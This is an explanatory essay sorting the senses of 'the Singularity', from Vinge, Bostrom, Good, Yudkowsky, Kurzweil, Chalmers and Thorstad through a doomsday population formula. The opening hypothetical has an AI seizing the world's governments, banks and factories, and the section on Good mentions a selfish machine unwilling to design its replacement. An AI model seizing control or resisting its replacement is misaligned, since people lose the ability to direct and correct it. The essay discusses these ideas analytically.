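Suppose that in 2029 an AI far more intelligent than any person takes control of the world's governments, banks and factories within six weeks, then decides that Earth has enough technology and permanently stops all research. Vinge's Post-Human era has begun, because people no longer decide what happens. But with research stopped, the AI never gets a planet-sized computer or a way to build things atom by atom, so its civilisation never reaches the posthuman stage as Bostrom defines it.

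Conversely, ordinary humans might spend fifty thousand years acquiring most physically possible technologies while enforcing a ban on any mind greater than their own. They would reach the posthuman stage with humans still running everything.

Vinge would have said that no such ban could last. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that forbidding it merely ensures that someone else gets it first. The argument is strong when rival states are competing and weaker under a single world government. Either way, it concerns what people would do, so it doesn't make the two definitions equivalent.

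The physicist Michael Nielsen suggested in 1998 that superhuman minds might also exist without taking charge, pointing out that Richard Feynman never ran for President. He added that humans and bacteria both have a good claim to be the dominant species on Earth, depending on what "dominant" means. Vinge found the comparison with bacteria especially interesting and agreed that humans and superhumans might share the same territory. Superhumanity, which he had called the essence of the Singularity, would then exist, but perhaps without a Post-Human era.

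### The discussion of 1998

Nielsen was taking part in a discussion that the economist Robin Hanson had organised because he thought conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine it critically. Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. Good, Drexler and Marvin Minsky were invited but didn't comment. An open debate followed on the Extropians' email list from 6 to 20 September 1998. The book chapter *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprints eight of the comments.

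Vinge noticed that the people he normally spoke to doubted that anyone could make a machine as intelligent as a human, while these commenters mostly accepted it. They instead attacked his claim that superhumans would be unknowable, so the discussion did little to test whether such minds would arrive at all.

### Could anyone predict what comes after?

In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, Vinge said he used the word "singularity" because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point".

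Bostrom had already objected in a 1997 message to the Extropians that if the Singularity is the point beyond which prediction fails, it depends on who is predicting. Someone who found a way to make a useful forecast would not face a Singularity, even while computing power grew explosively.

In his 1998 comment, Bostrom separated three claims: Superintelligence, Verticality (an almost vertical rise in the rate of progress) and Unpredictability. He asked whether the first two would still amount to a singularity if people had predicted the results correctly. He thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition, because it created a "mental block". Also, if people can't know anything about the world after the Singularity, they have no reason to try to bring about a good one.

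Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences competed, he thought economics would explain some of their behaviour. And since a superintelligence would have great power to make the world fit its values, one could learn a lot by asking what values its makers would give it. Bostrom saw that this last method would fail if the makers accidentally created a machine with values they had not intended.

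He also conceded to Vinge that we might know a future civilisation would maximise pleasure without being able to work out how it would arrange matter to do so, or what its pleasures would feel like. In that sense posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, even if we could predict much of what they did.

Nielsen thought people were setting too high a standard for prediction. The result of the 1996 American presidential election was not certain beforehand, but anyone following it could give Bill Clinton a very high probability of winning. A future would be unpredictable only if we had no grounds for thinking any outcome more likely than another. We have some grounds, because even a superintelligence would have to obey physics, which seems to rule out signals faster than light.

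The programmer Hal Finney questioned the popular comparison between humans and insects. Insects may not understand anything, so it proves little that they don't understand us. But Finney pointed out that a butterfly has a working model of its surroundings, which it uses to find flowers and avoid large animals, including people. Some people do try to catch butterflies, so the butterfly is right to flee, even though it can recognise them only as large animals. Fleas, lice and cockroaches have thrived for thousands of years by living close to us. Finney concluded that people might predict some simple aspects of posthuman behaviour without being able to think anything like posthumans.

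He was right that a creature can make limited predictions about a far more intelligent one, but his examples are also rather discouraging. A butterfly avoids people because large animals had been a danger to its ancestors for millions of years, and we would have no such history with posthumans. A cockroach's model of a kitchen doesn't include insecticide, and our predictions about posthumans could also fail where they mattered most.

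Hanson's answer, which doesn't depend on evolution, is that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas humans have language and general reasoning. A creature that can think abstractly and knows a good deal about minds can learn about minds more capable than its own, if someone explains them in enough detail. Groups of people already understand things that no single member does. Hanson concluded that the future is as hard to foresee as usual, but not completely hidden from us beyond some point.

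Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against this. He distinguished a mild claim, that progress in a superhuman world would be less knowable than past progress, from his stronger claim that it would be unknowable. He thought the mild claim still very credible. His intuition still favoured the strong one, but over the previous five or ten years he had come to find a view like Hanson's more plausible. He suggested that the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human's, but have extraordinarily good intuition supplied by a vast amount of unconscious processing.

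### Would everything change at once?

Max More had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but he did not see why superintelligence should quickly follow. He argued that plenty of human-level minds already existed, and they had not yet worked out how to make smarter ones. An AI might think faster than one researcher, but dividing the work among many researchers could have much the same effect.

More also doubted that a superintelligence could transform the world in a few weeks, and wrote, "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity." He argued that it would need money, equipment and the cooperation of slower people and organisations. Businesses, he observed, had used computers for decades before their productivity rose much, because they first had to reorganise their work.

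This is a good objection to the idea that the change would happen within days. It is less convincing over several years, because More assumed that a superintelligence would still depend on existing institutions, whereas Vinge expected such beings to have their own infrastructure soon.

Hanson argued that cleverer workers don't automatically mean faster growth. If thinking becomes cheaper once, some kinds of production become cheaper once, and the economy makes a single jump. An economy growing by 3 per cent a year might suddenly become half as large again, then keep growing at the old rate. The runaway that Vinge described requires each improvement to make the next one come sooner. Hanson doubted this would happen because people tend to make the easiest improvements first. Computers had made engineers much more capable for decades, but chips had not improved at a faster rate because they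 had become harder to design.

### What was left of the idea?

Vinge repeatedly reduced his position to two claims: that creating superhuman intelligence seemed plausible if technical progress continued for "another few years", and that its existence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He described very rapid change, which Bostrom had called Verticality, as only a plausible side effect.

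In *Singularity*, a message to the list on 7 September, Hanson (1998) accepted most of this. He found it hard to object to "qualitatively less understandable". He wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants might become very hard for us to imagine if they kept improving their technology for another billion years. He considered Vinge radical for suggesting that something similar would probably happen within a few years of the first superhuman AI, which Vinge thought was only decades away.

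Hanson then attacked the analogy with evolution. As he read it, Vinge was claiming that faster processors make progress faster. He objected that progress had sped up greatly over the previous hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become enormously faster in the twentieth century without much increase in the rate of economic growth. These facts show that processor speed alone doesn't determine progress, but not what would happen if computers could do all the thinking that people do. Finney made roughly this point on the list, suggesting that computers might have mattered little so far because they still supplied such a small share of the world's thinking.

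In a message of 11 September, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called Vinge's idea correct but too abstract to check for flaws. He thought people could argue usefully only about a specific model, such as a particular design for a self-improving AI, and he offered his own analysis in Vinge's defence. Hanson thought the assumptions in Yudkowsky's analysis were too unusual to represent Vinge's, and said he would settle for a consensus that Vinge had not supported his vision with a coherent analysis.

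On 16 September Vinge restated his two claims to the list and added that they left the form of the post-human world entirely open. Hanson gave up and concluded that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". In Hanson's view, Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon this would happen and how fast things would change afterwards, but they were not part of his concept, and he was unwilling to elaborate on or defend them.

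Hanson was right about speed. In the same message Vinge allowed for both a "hard takeoff" and a "soft takeoff". His 2003 notes define a hard takeoff as a transition to superhuman control in a few hundred hours, and a soft one as a transition over decades, perhaps more than a century. Because the concept covers both, it contains no claim about speed. Anyone who had read in 1993 that the Post-Human era would begin within a month or two could reasonably have expected such a claim. Vinge had argued for rapid change, but his message did not answer Hanson's objections to that argument.

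Hanson was less fair about dates, because Vinge's first claim included "another few years". But the claim was very cautious, since it is hard to imagine what could refute the statement that something is plausible if progress continues.

Hanson's summary also leaves out Vinge's second claim. Perhaps Hanson no longer thought it worth mentioning, since he had accepted it nine days earlier, but Vinge did not consider it minor. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) defined the Singularity as the creation of beings who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension, and described later events as "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". He meant changes that nobody could explain to us. The Industrial Revolution was a big change, but a patient teacher could have explained a steam engine or a factory to someone from 1700. Vinge had only intuition and analogy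 to support his claim, but it is much more definite than the one that remains in Hanson's summary.

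## Which different claims are called the Singularity?

By 2007 people were using "Singularity" for Vinge's idea and several others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, annoyed to find them "mashed up into Singularity paste", sorted them into three schools in a post for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), which he had founded as the Singularity Institute. Each school has a fairly modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

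### Yudkowsky's three schools

The *accelerating change* school includes the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up. Change is faster now than it was 500 years ago, and it was faster then than 5,000 years ago. People therefore expect too little change when they assume the future will bring about as much as they have seen in their own lifetimes. The school's strong claim is that technology follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so we can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive, including AI.

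Yudkowsky attributed the *event horizon* school to Vinge. Its core claim is that once technology improves on human brains, which have produced all the progress of the last hundred thousand years, the future will be different in kind and far stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all. You would have to play as well as the chess computer Deep Blue to know where it will move, and you would have to be at least as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it will do. But a weak player can predict that Deep Blue will win, so the chess example doesn't show that everything about such a future is unpredictable.

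Yudkowsky belongs to the *intelligence explosion* school, in which he also placed I. J. Good. Its core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that increases intelligence creates a feedback loop. For example, people with computer interfaces in their brains would probably use their extra intelligence to design better interfaces. In the strong version, each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like fissions in a nuclear chain reaction. With an average of 0.9, one improvement would lead to only about nine more before the chain died out, whereas with 1.1, the fiftieth round alone would contain more than a hundred. In the strong version, progress would run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons and reach superintelligence before it hit any physical limit.

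Yudkowsky wrote that the core claims support one another, but he didn't spell out how. One explanation is that if advances in technology speed up further advances, people may learn to improve on human intelligence sooner than they expect. Better minds would then develop technology faster, accelerating change further. Because those minds wouldn't be human, the results would be more likely to differ in kind from anything people have made. This reasoning doesn't require a date or imply that forecasting is impossible.

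The three strong claims do conflict. One implies that we can predict how powerful computers will be in 2099 by extending Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. If the strong event horizon claim is true, nobody can make that prediction, because superhuman minds will be deciding what to build. If the strong explosion claim is true, the prediction is much too low. The event horizon and explosion claims also conflict with each other, because predicting that improvement will continue all the way to superintelligence means predicting something about what superhuman minds will do.

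Yudkowsky called the event horizon thesis the original meaning of "Singularity", although Vinge himself had named superhumanity as its essence.

### Speed and unpredictability

Writers often combine unpredictability with speed. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* defines the Singularity as an unprecedented break in human history, set off by AIs "comprehensively more intelligent than humans", that takes perhaps a decade at most and has outcomes that are practically impossible to foresee. All four conditions are meant to be necessary, so if such AIs transformed the world over thirty years, or if somebody foresaw the outcome, the change would not count as a Singularity.

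In *The Transhumanist FAQ*, Bostrom described the singularity as a point at which the curve of progress becomes nearly vertical and the world changes almost beyond recognition within months, days or even hours. He treated unpredictability as a separate claim, "logically distinct from abruptness of development".

The speed of a change doesn't determine whether people can predict it. When engineers demolish a tower block with explosives, it comes down in seconds, but they know beforehand roughly where the rubble will land. English has changed gradually since Chaucer's time, yet nobody in 1400 could have predicted how people would speak it now. Speed does make forecasting harder, though not impossible, because a forecaster who checks a prediction every year can correct it ten times during a ten-year change but not at all during a change that takes a week.

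### Sandberg's longer list

Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings in the literature:

- accelerating change, in which technology grows exponentially or faster;
- self-improving technology, in which better tools speed up the development of still better ones;
- an intelligence explosion;
- the emergence of superintelligence;
- a prediction horizon, which is Yudkowsky's event horizon under another name;
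- a phase transition, in which a new form of organisation appears, perhaps because posthumans or AIs succeed humanity;
- a complexity disaster, in which growing interconnection brings larger rewards but also more instability, until there is a crisis;
- an inflection point, at which progress stops speeding up and begins to slow down;
- infinite progress, in which the rate of progress in some field becomes infinite within a finite time.

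Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought that few people, if any, found infinite progress plausible. He added that a singularity could be local or global and could unfold at the speed of computers, human lives or history. He noted that even Vinge's essay uses several of the meanings.

He also matched the meanings with models. Most are equations for growth, but some of the others show how much the meanings differ. The researcher Hamacher modelled a market in which price and quantity keep adjusting to each other. With some settings, small uncertainties grow until nobody can forecast either one, so the model has a prediction horizon without including a superhuman mind. Hanson's economic history describes humanity moving from hunting to farming and from farming to industry, which means that if a singularity is a phase transition, more than one has already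 happened.

The cyberneticist Valentin Turchin wrote about another kind of phase transition, in which separate systems become parts of a larger one that controls them. Single cells did this when they formed animals. On this view, some or all of humanity might in the future become part of a superorganism. Sandberg pointed out that the model is largely qualitative, and that the transition is undefined without a detailed account of the parts.

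### The mere arrival of superhuman intelligence

Yudkowsky had used a simpler definition five years before he described the three schools. In a March 2002 message to the Extropians' email list, he wrote that the Singularity is the point at which technology improves on human intelligence. This definition covers only that event, and leaves open whether the greater mind would design a still greater one and whether people could foresee what it would do.

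A Singularity need not involve accelerating progress. In a model that Sandberg called a linear takeover, machine intelligence rises at a constant rate while human intelligence stays the same. Suppose nearly all adults score between 90 and 110 on some test, and machines start at zero and gain two points a year. For 45 years, every machine does worse than nearly every adult. Within the next ten years, machines pass almost everyone. People would probably remember a sudden leap, although the machines had improved at the same rate throughout.

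### The moment of fastest progress

The old Extropian FAQ defined the Singularity as the time when progress is fastest, a definition Yudkowsky rejected. Hibbert, Eder and colleagues, in *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, argue that progress has sped up because of a feedback loop. Agriculture, for example, supported more people, and more brains discovered the next technology sooner. But progress will slow, they argue, as it approaches fundamental limits such as the speed of light, so it must peak at some time. They call this moment singular because it happens only once in human history.

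Yudkowsky complained that this was just a definition and asked what else made the moment interesting. He was a little unfair, since the FAQ does argue that if progress speeds up and later slows down, there must be a time when it is fastest. But the argument doesn't show how fast progress will be then. The peak might be only slightly above today's rate, or it might be behind us. Sandberg cites D. J. LePoire, who fitted curves to the history of physics and found a midpoint of 1925, so on this definition the Singularity in physics may already have happened.

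The FAQ gives 2035 as the most common guess for the Singularity's "near edge". Its main evidence is a 1998 calculation that a brain had about 50,000 times the raw power of the computers one could buy for the cost of hiring an engineer. If the computing power that money could buy doubled every two years, it would match a brain's in about 32 years. If the calculation is right, it dates the start of a surge in the brainpower available for research, and the fastest progress could come much later.

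Hibbert and colleagues knew that Vinge meant something else. They took his Singularity to be the time beyond which we can no longer say anything useful about the future. They expected this horizon to move with us, in which case nobody will ever reach it.

### Kurzweil's merger

Kurzweil only partly fits the accelerating change school, where Yudkowsky placed him. The Singularity entry on LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky started, also places him there and gives his date for the Singularity as 2045. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil defined the Singularity as a future period when technological change will be so rapid, and its effects so deep, that it will irreversibly transform human life. But he also described it as the culmination of a merger between our biological thinking and our technology. He expected people to be partly machines by then, so he didn't think machines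 would simply leave them behind.

Kurzweil expected computers to reach human-level intelligence by 2029. He chose 2045 for the Singularity because he thought the nonbiological intelligence created in that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. In his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer: When We Merge with AI*, he keeps both dates and still predicts that humans will merge with AI. He expects that during the 2030s, tiny robots in the brain will begin to connect people's neocortex to remote computers.

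His two dates are sixteen years apart. Someone who agreed with his whole forecast but used Yudkowsky's 2002 definition might put the Singularity around 2030, when machines first surpass us, and would disagree with him only about what the word means. The merger also makes it harder to say when AI has surpassed humans. If people think partly with the best available machines, the most intelligent human may remain as intelligent as the most intelligent computer.

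### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The intelligence explosion is the most carefully argued of these claims. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, began with a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. If engineers could build that, he thought, they could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the cost, and a baby Newton for only a little more. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. The result would be an "explosive" development in science, far faster than any before it. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

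Good himself saw that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, so he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He also considered that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. He thought it "odds on" that there was none, but if there was, he put his hopes in specially bred human geniuses.

In the famous version, from 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design even better ones. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would be left far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".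 Vinge includes that condition when he quotes the sentence, but many others, including Sandberg and the philosopher David Chalmers, leave it out.

According to *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, and that the explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way". So Good also combined a claim about feedback with a claim about what people can foresee.

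The argument has a gap. A machine that is better than any human at designing machines can design a better machine than humans can, but not necessarily one better than itself. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, fills the gap for the first step. If humans designed the machine, it is no better than the best machine humans can design, so it can design one better than itself. The next machine has no human designer, however, so continuing the sequence requires a further assumption.

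### Chalmers's numbered premises

Chalmers wanted opponents to be able to see exactly what they had to deny. He used "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
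2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon afterwards.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon afterwards.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon" means within decades. Each line also has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or an effective ban. Chalmers did not count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would have made his conclusion trivial.

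He gave two reasons for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people with foresight should be able to produce it faster. In 2010 he thought human-level AI more likely than not by 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

The second premise depends on how people make AI. Chalmers called a method extendible if it is easy to improve and if improving it yields more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction isn't extendible, because improving the sex doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. But programmers can usually improve a program, and a better learning algorithm should produce a better learner.

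Chalmers's third premise relies on what he called a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Whether there is an explosion depends almost entirely on whether this thesis holds. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if a gain of 10 per cent leads to one of only 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above the starting point, however many generations follow.

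The argument for an intelligence explosion also depends on how one measures intelligence. Machines that score 100, 200, 400 and 800 on some scale are doubling every time. On a logarithmic scale, the same machines score 2, 2.3, 2.6 and 2.9, so each proportional gain is smaller than the last. Chalmers recognised the problem and required a measure that fits our intuitions about intelligence. He also offered a version of the argument that doesn't rely on general intelligence. It needs only one ability that helps to create more of itself, perhaps programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. Without that link, programming might improve enormously while wisdom hardly improved.

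David Chalmers distinguished an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which faster processors design still faster processors. Either could happen without the other. He thought the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion was that humans or machines would choose not to bring it about.

### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, is willing to grant that general intelligence makes sense and that machines may come close to the human level. What he doubts is the growth. His target is the claim that self-improving AI will grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond us. He gives five reasons for doubt:

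- An extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced less than one.
- A single bottleneck can slow a whole process. If programmers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm but not the remaining tenth, it can never run more than ten times as fast.
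- Physical limits intervene. Packed transistors overheat, and the best ones are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom.
- Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. The best chips of 2022 had about 33 million times as many transistors as those of 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

Thorstad then argues that Chalmers did little to overcome these doubts. Chalmers had supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Their design abilities seemed to differ only slightly, but Turing designed a computer and most people design nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent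 than he was and still unable to do what he did.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that AI might become easier to improve as it became more capable. He supported this partly with Moore's law, assuming that computers had kept doubling in capacity while the effort to improve them stayed about the same. Thorstad points out that the research effort needed to sustain the doublings grew about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

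Thorstad is right to criticize the use of Turing as evidence, since one example from the 1940s can't show what would happen over 49 generations. But he also argues against a stronger conclusion than the one Chalmers drew. He argues that exponential growth is often too slow for an intelligence explosion, because even doubling every two years would take twenty years to make AI a thousand times more intelligent. Chalmers allowed decades for that step, so twenty years is consistent with his conclusion.

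The evidence about chips can also support either side. Ideas became harder to find, but the doublings continued for more than forty years because companies hired more researchers. If AI could do the research, laboratories could add researchers by copying the AI. *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to the sceptics by Tom Davidson and a co-author, raises this possibility, and readers argued about it when the paper appeared online. The co-author asked them to imagine duplicating Ava, a talented researcher. A company that hires more people must eventually take less talented ones, but every copy of Ava would be as good as the original. A commenter answered that the copies would all share her blind spots, and that science needs people who disagree. That worry is reasonable, though more so for a thousand copies than for ten.

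Thorstad's last point again depends on the choice of scale. His evidence includes a 2022 survey in which exponential increases in computing brought only linear gains, for instance in chess ratings. But each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by about ten, so the same progress is exponential when measured in odds. The survey also predates most of the recent progress in AI, so it is weak evidence about current systems.

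His point about limits is harder to answer, but its force depends on how far away the limits are. If research could speed up at most tenfold, people could still do a decade's work in a year. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that the fastest kind of growth would probably end when the time needed to produce each new generation of AI could get no shorter, but a great deal could happen before then.

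Some philosophers now defend a smaller claim. *Rebooting the singularity* separates weak and strong versions of the hypothesis and argues that the weak version is much easier to support and nearly as worrying. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement might still, within a short time, change what AI can do enough to affect safety. Thorstad's arguments are much stronger against growth that continues through many orders of magnitude than against a few years of very rapid improvement.

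All of this concerns only the intelligence explosion. Even if Thorstad is right about every point, AI could still surpass all humans, as it does in a linear takeover, and people could still merge with machines by some slower route. The Extropian definition requires progress to slow down eventually, so his evidence about diminishing returns supports it.

### One history, eight verdicts

The table sets out the main senses. It treats abrupt change as a separate claim, since the FAQ defined it separately from unpredictability.

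| Sense | Claim | Proponent | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Technology produces minds more intelligent than any human | Yudkowsky in 2002 | A system that outperforms the best people in practically every field | Proof that no technology can do this; a missed date refutes only the date |
| Abrupt change | The curve of progress becomes nearly vertical | *The Transhumanist FAQ* | A world changed almost beyond recognition within months | Decades of superhuman AI with only gradual change |
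| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself and keeps speeding up | Kurzweil | Faster and faster progress on many independent measures | A long slowdown in most fields without a war or disaster to explain it |
| Event horizon | People cannot predict what happens once greater minds exist | Vinge | Careful earlier forecasts that do no better than guesses | Earlier forecasts that keep turning out right |
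| Intelligence explosion | Intelligent systems design more intelligent ones, leaving human ability far behind | Good | Many generations of AI, each designing a much better successor | AI that designs better than people do, and tries, but makes smaller and smaller gains |
| Fastest progress | Progress reaches a single peak and then slows | The Extropian FAQ | A lasting decline after the peak | Progress that never slows, or a later and higher peak |
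| New organisation | People or machines become parts of a new kind of whole | Turchin | A larger system that controls its members, who can no longer live apart from it | Hard to say, unless someone first describes the new system |
| Merger | Human and machine intelligence join, and human life changes irreversibly | Kurzweil | People who do much of their thinking outside their brains by 2045 | People in 2045 who still think only with their brains |

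In one hypothetical case, world output has been doubling once a year since the late 2020s. AI passes every human at every intellectual task in 2031, and output keeps doubling once a year for the next twenty years.

The Singularity happened in 2031 if the word means the arrival of superhuman intelligence, but not if it means an abrupt change, because the growth rate of output doesn't suddenly change in that year or any other. Output only doubles each year, though the resulting growth of about a thousandfold in ten years would feel very fast to anyone alive today.

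Whether change is accelerating depends on how one measures it. When each year adds twice as much output as the year before, growth speeds up in absolute terms but stays constant in percentage terms. The accelerating change school's strong claim holds up under either measure, because anyone who extended the curve in 2030 would have been right about output in 2050.

That same forecast refutes the strong event horizon claim, because it correctly predicted something about a world with superhuman minds. The core claim may still hold, because the forecaster knew how much the world would produce in 2050 but may have had no idea what the products would be.

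No one knows whether there has been an intelligence explosion. The first two of Chalmers's premises have come true, but output figures can't show whether the third has. Machines might have become thousands of times more intelligent while mines and building sites limited production to doubling once a year, or their intelligence might have stalled just above the human level. Yudkowsky's strong claim looks false if output is any guide to technology, because output growth didn't speed up when the greater minds arrived.

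The moment of fastest progress hasn't come by 2051, at least in absolute terms. A new kind of organisation may or may not have appeared, since factories can double their output whether they are run by people, by AIs, or by something larger that includes both. It's also unclear from the history whether anyone has merged with a machine. AI surpasses everyone in 2031, fourteen years before Kurzweil's forecast date.

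## Does anything in the Singularity go to infinity?

In mathematics, a singularity often involves something becoming infinite. Most futurist senses of the word don't include this claim, and Sandberg complained that the name had led people to dismiss the whole idea as unphysical. The metaphor could still fit, because some kinds of growth reach infinity on a definite date, although exponential growth, the kind futurists mention most often, does not.

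### Exponential growth has no knee

A quantity grows exponentially if it always takes the same time to double. Something that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years and about 10^30 after a hundred. The quantity is finite at every date, and no date is mathematically different from the ones before it.

On an ordinary graph, an exponential curve seems to run flat for a long time, bend at a "knee" and then shoot upwards. Where the knee appears depends on where the graph stops, because the curve reaches a tenth of its final height a little over three doublings before the right-hand edge. If the curve doubles every year and the graph ends at year 10, the knee appears at about year 7. If the graph runs to year 20, the knee moves to about year 17, and the curve looks flat at year 10 because its height there is only about a thousandth of its final height. On a logarithmic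 graph, where every doubling takes up the same height, the curve is a straight line.

Kurzweil told his readers that technology was approaching the knee of its curve. He could have said this at any date, because an exponential curve appears to have a knee a few doublings before wherever the graph ends. His best-known chart, which shows how much computing a thousand dollars could buy during the twentieth century, is harder to dismiss. The line curves upwards even on a logarithmic scale, so the growth was faster than exponential.

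Kurzweil's explanation, which Sandberg summarises, is a "law of accelerating returns". Better methods help people find still better ones, which gives exponential growth. As a technology proves worthwhile, people also put more resources into it, so the rate of growth also grows exponentially. Suppose a quantity doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third, and so on. After ten years it has doubled 1,023 times and grown by a factor with 308 digits, but it is still finite, as it will be at every later date. Kurzweil's law therefore gives no infinity in 2045, the year he chose for the Singularity because of how much machine intelligence he expected by then.

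The economist John Quiggin objected that no exponential trend can continue indefinitely. In a 2005 review, reprinted in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin 2026), he noted that if transistors kept shrinking at the same rate, they would have to be smaller than atoms within about fifteen years. Kurzweil's answer was that a new kind of computing would take over, as transistors had from vacuum tubes. A trend in computing also doesn't show how fast everything else is changing. Quiggin pointed out that his copy of Kurzweil's book had taken six weeks to reach him from America, about as long as a steamship would have taken in his great-grandfather's day.

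### Growth that does reach infinity

For exponential growth, the rate of change is proportional to the quantity itself, or dx/dt = k·x. If the exponent is slightly greater than one, the equation becomes

dx/dt = k·x^(1+e)

where e is any number above zero (not the mathematical constant 2.718). Dividing both sides by x^(1+e) and integrating from a starting value x0 gives

x0^(−e) − x^(−e) = e·k·t

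As x grows, x^(−e) shrinks towards zero, so the left side approaches x0^(−e). The right side keeps rising steadily and reaches that value at

t = 1/(e·k·x0^e)

By then x has passed every finite number. This is hyperbolic growth, and the date is a true mathematical singularity.

The date depends heavily on e. If x0 is 1 and k is 0.03 a year, x reaches infinity after about 33 years when e is 1, but after about 3,300 years when e is 0.01. In the second case, x would be about 21 times its original size after a century, compared with about 20 times under ordinary exponential growth at the same initial rate. With real data, nobody could be confident which of these last two curves they were looking at, although only the first ever reaches infinity.

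Counting doublings shows how a quantity can grow to infinity in a finite time. Under this equation, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took. Suppose the first takes 12 months and each later one takes 80 per cent as long as the one before. Together they take 12 + 9.6 + 7.68 + ... = 12/(1 − 0.8) = 60 months. The quantity has grown a thousandfold by month 54 and a millionfold soon after month 59, and infinitely many doublings occur before month 60.

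A minimum doubling time would remove this singularity. Suppose no doubling can take less than a month. The quantity then follows the original schedule for twelve doublings and afterwards doubles once a month. At month 60 it is still finite, at about 70,000 times its starting size, and it continues to grow exponentially. A minimum of one second would also remove the singularity, although the growth before month 60 would be far more extreme.

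Shrinking doubling times are not enough to make a quantity reach infinity, either. If the nth doubling takes 12/n months, the doublings take 12 months, then 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and so on, getting as short as you like. But their total length grows without limit, so the quantity never reaches infinity. Kurzweil's double exponential behaves in much the same way.

### Friday, 13 November 2026

In *Doomsday*, a paper in *Science*, three researchers at the University of Illinois fitted a hyperbola to the world's population (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960). Biologists usually model a population's growth as slowing when its numbers rise, because animals in a crowded space compete. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, eventually stop increasing. *Doomsday* suggested that humans might be different because they can communicate. People form coalitions against nature, and if larger coalitions are more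 effective, the growth rate would rise with population.

That assumption gives the equation above. They fitted it to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and got

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent corresponds to an e of about 1.01, so each doubling takes roughly half as long as the one before. The typical gap between the formula and the estimates was about 7 per cent. When t reaches 2026.87, the bottom of the fraction is zero and the population is infinite.

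The decimal .87 covers about four days in mid-November. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained to *Newsweek* that the 13th was von Foerster's birthday and that the exact date was a joke (Gibbs, 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*). Von Foerster's paper gives a margin of 5.5 years either way.

The table compares the formula with the approximate actual population.

| Year | Formula | Actual population | Doubling time in the formula |
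|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 34 years |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion | 20 years |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 14 years |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 3.5 years |

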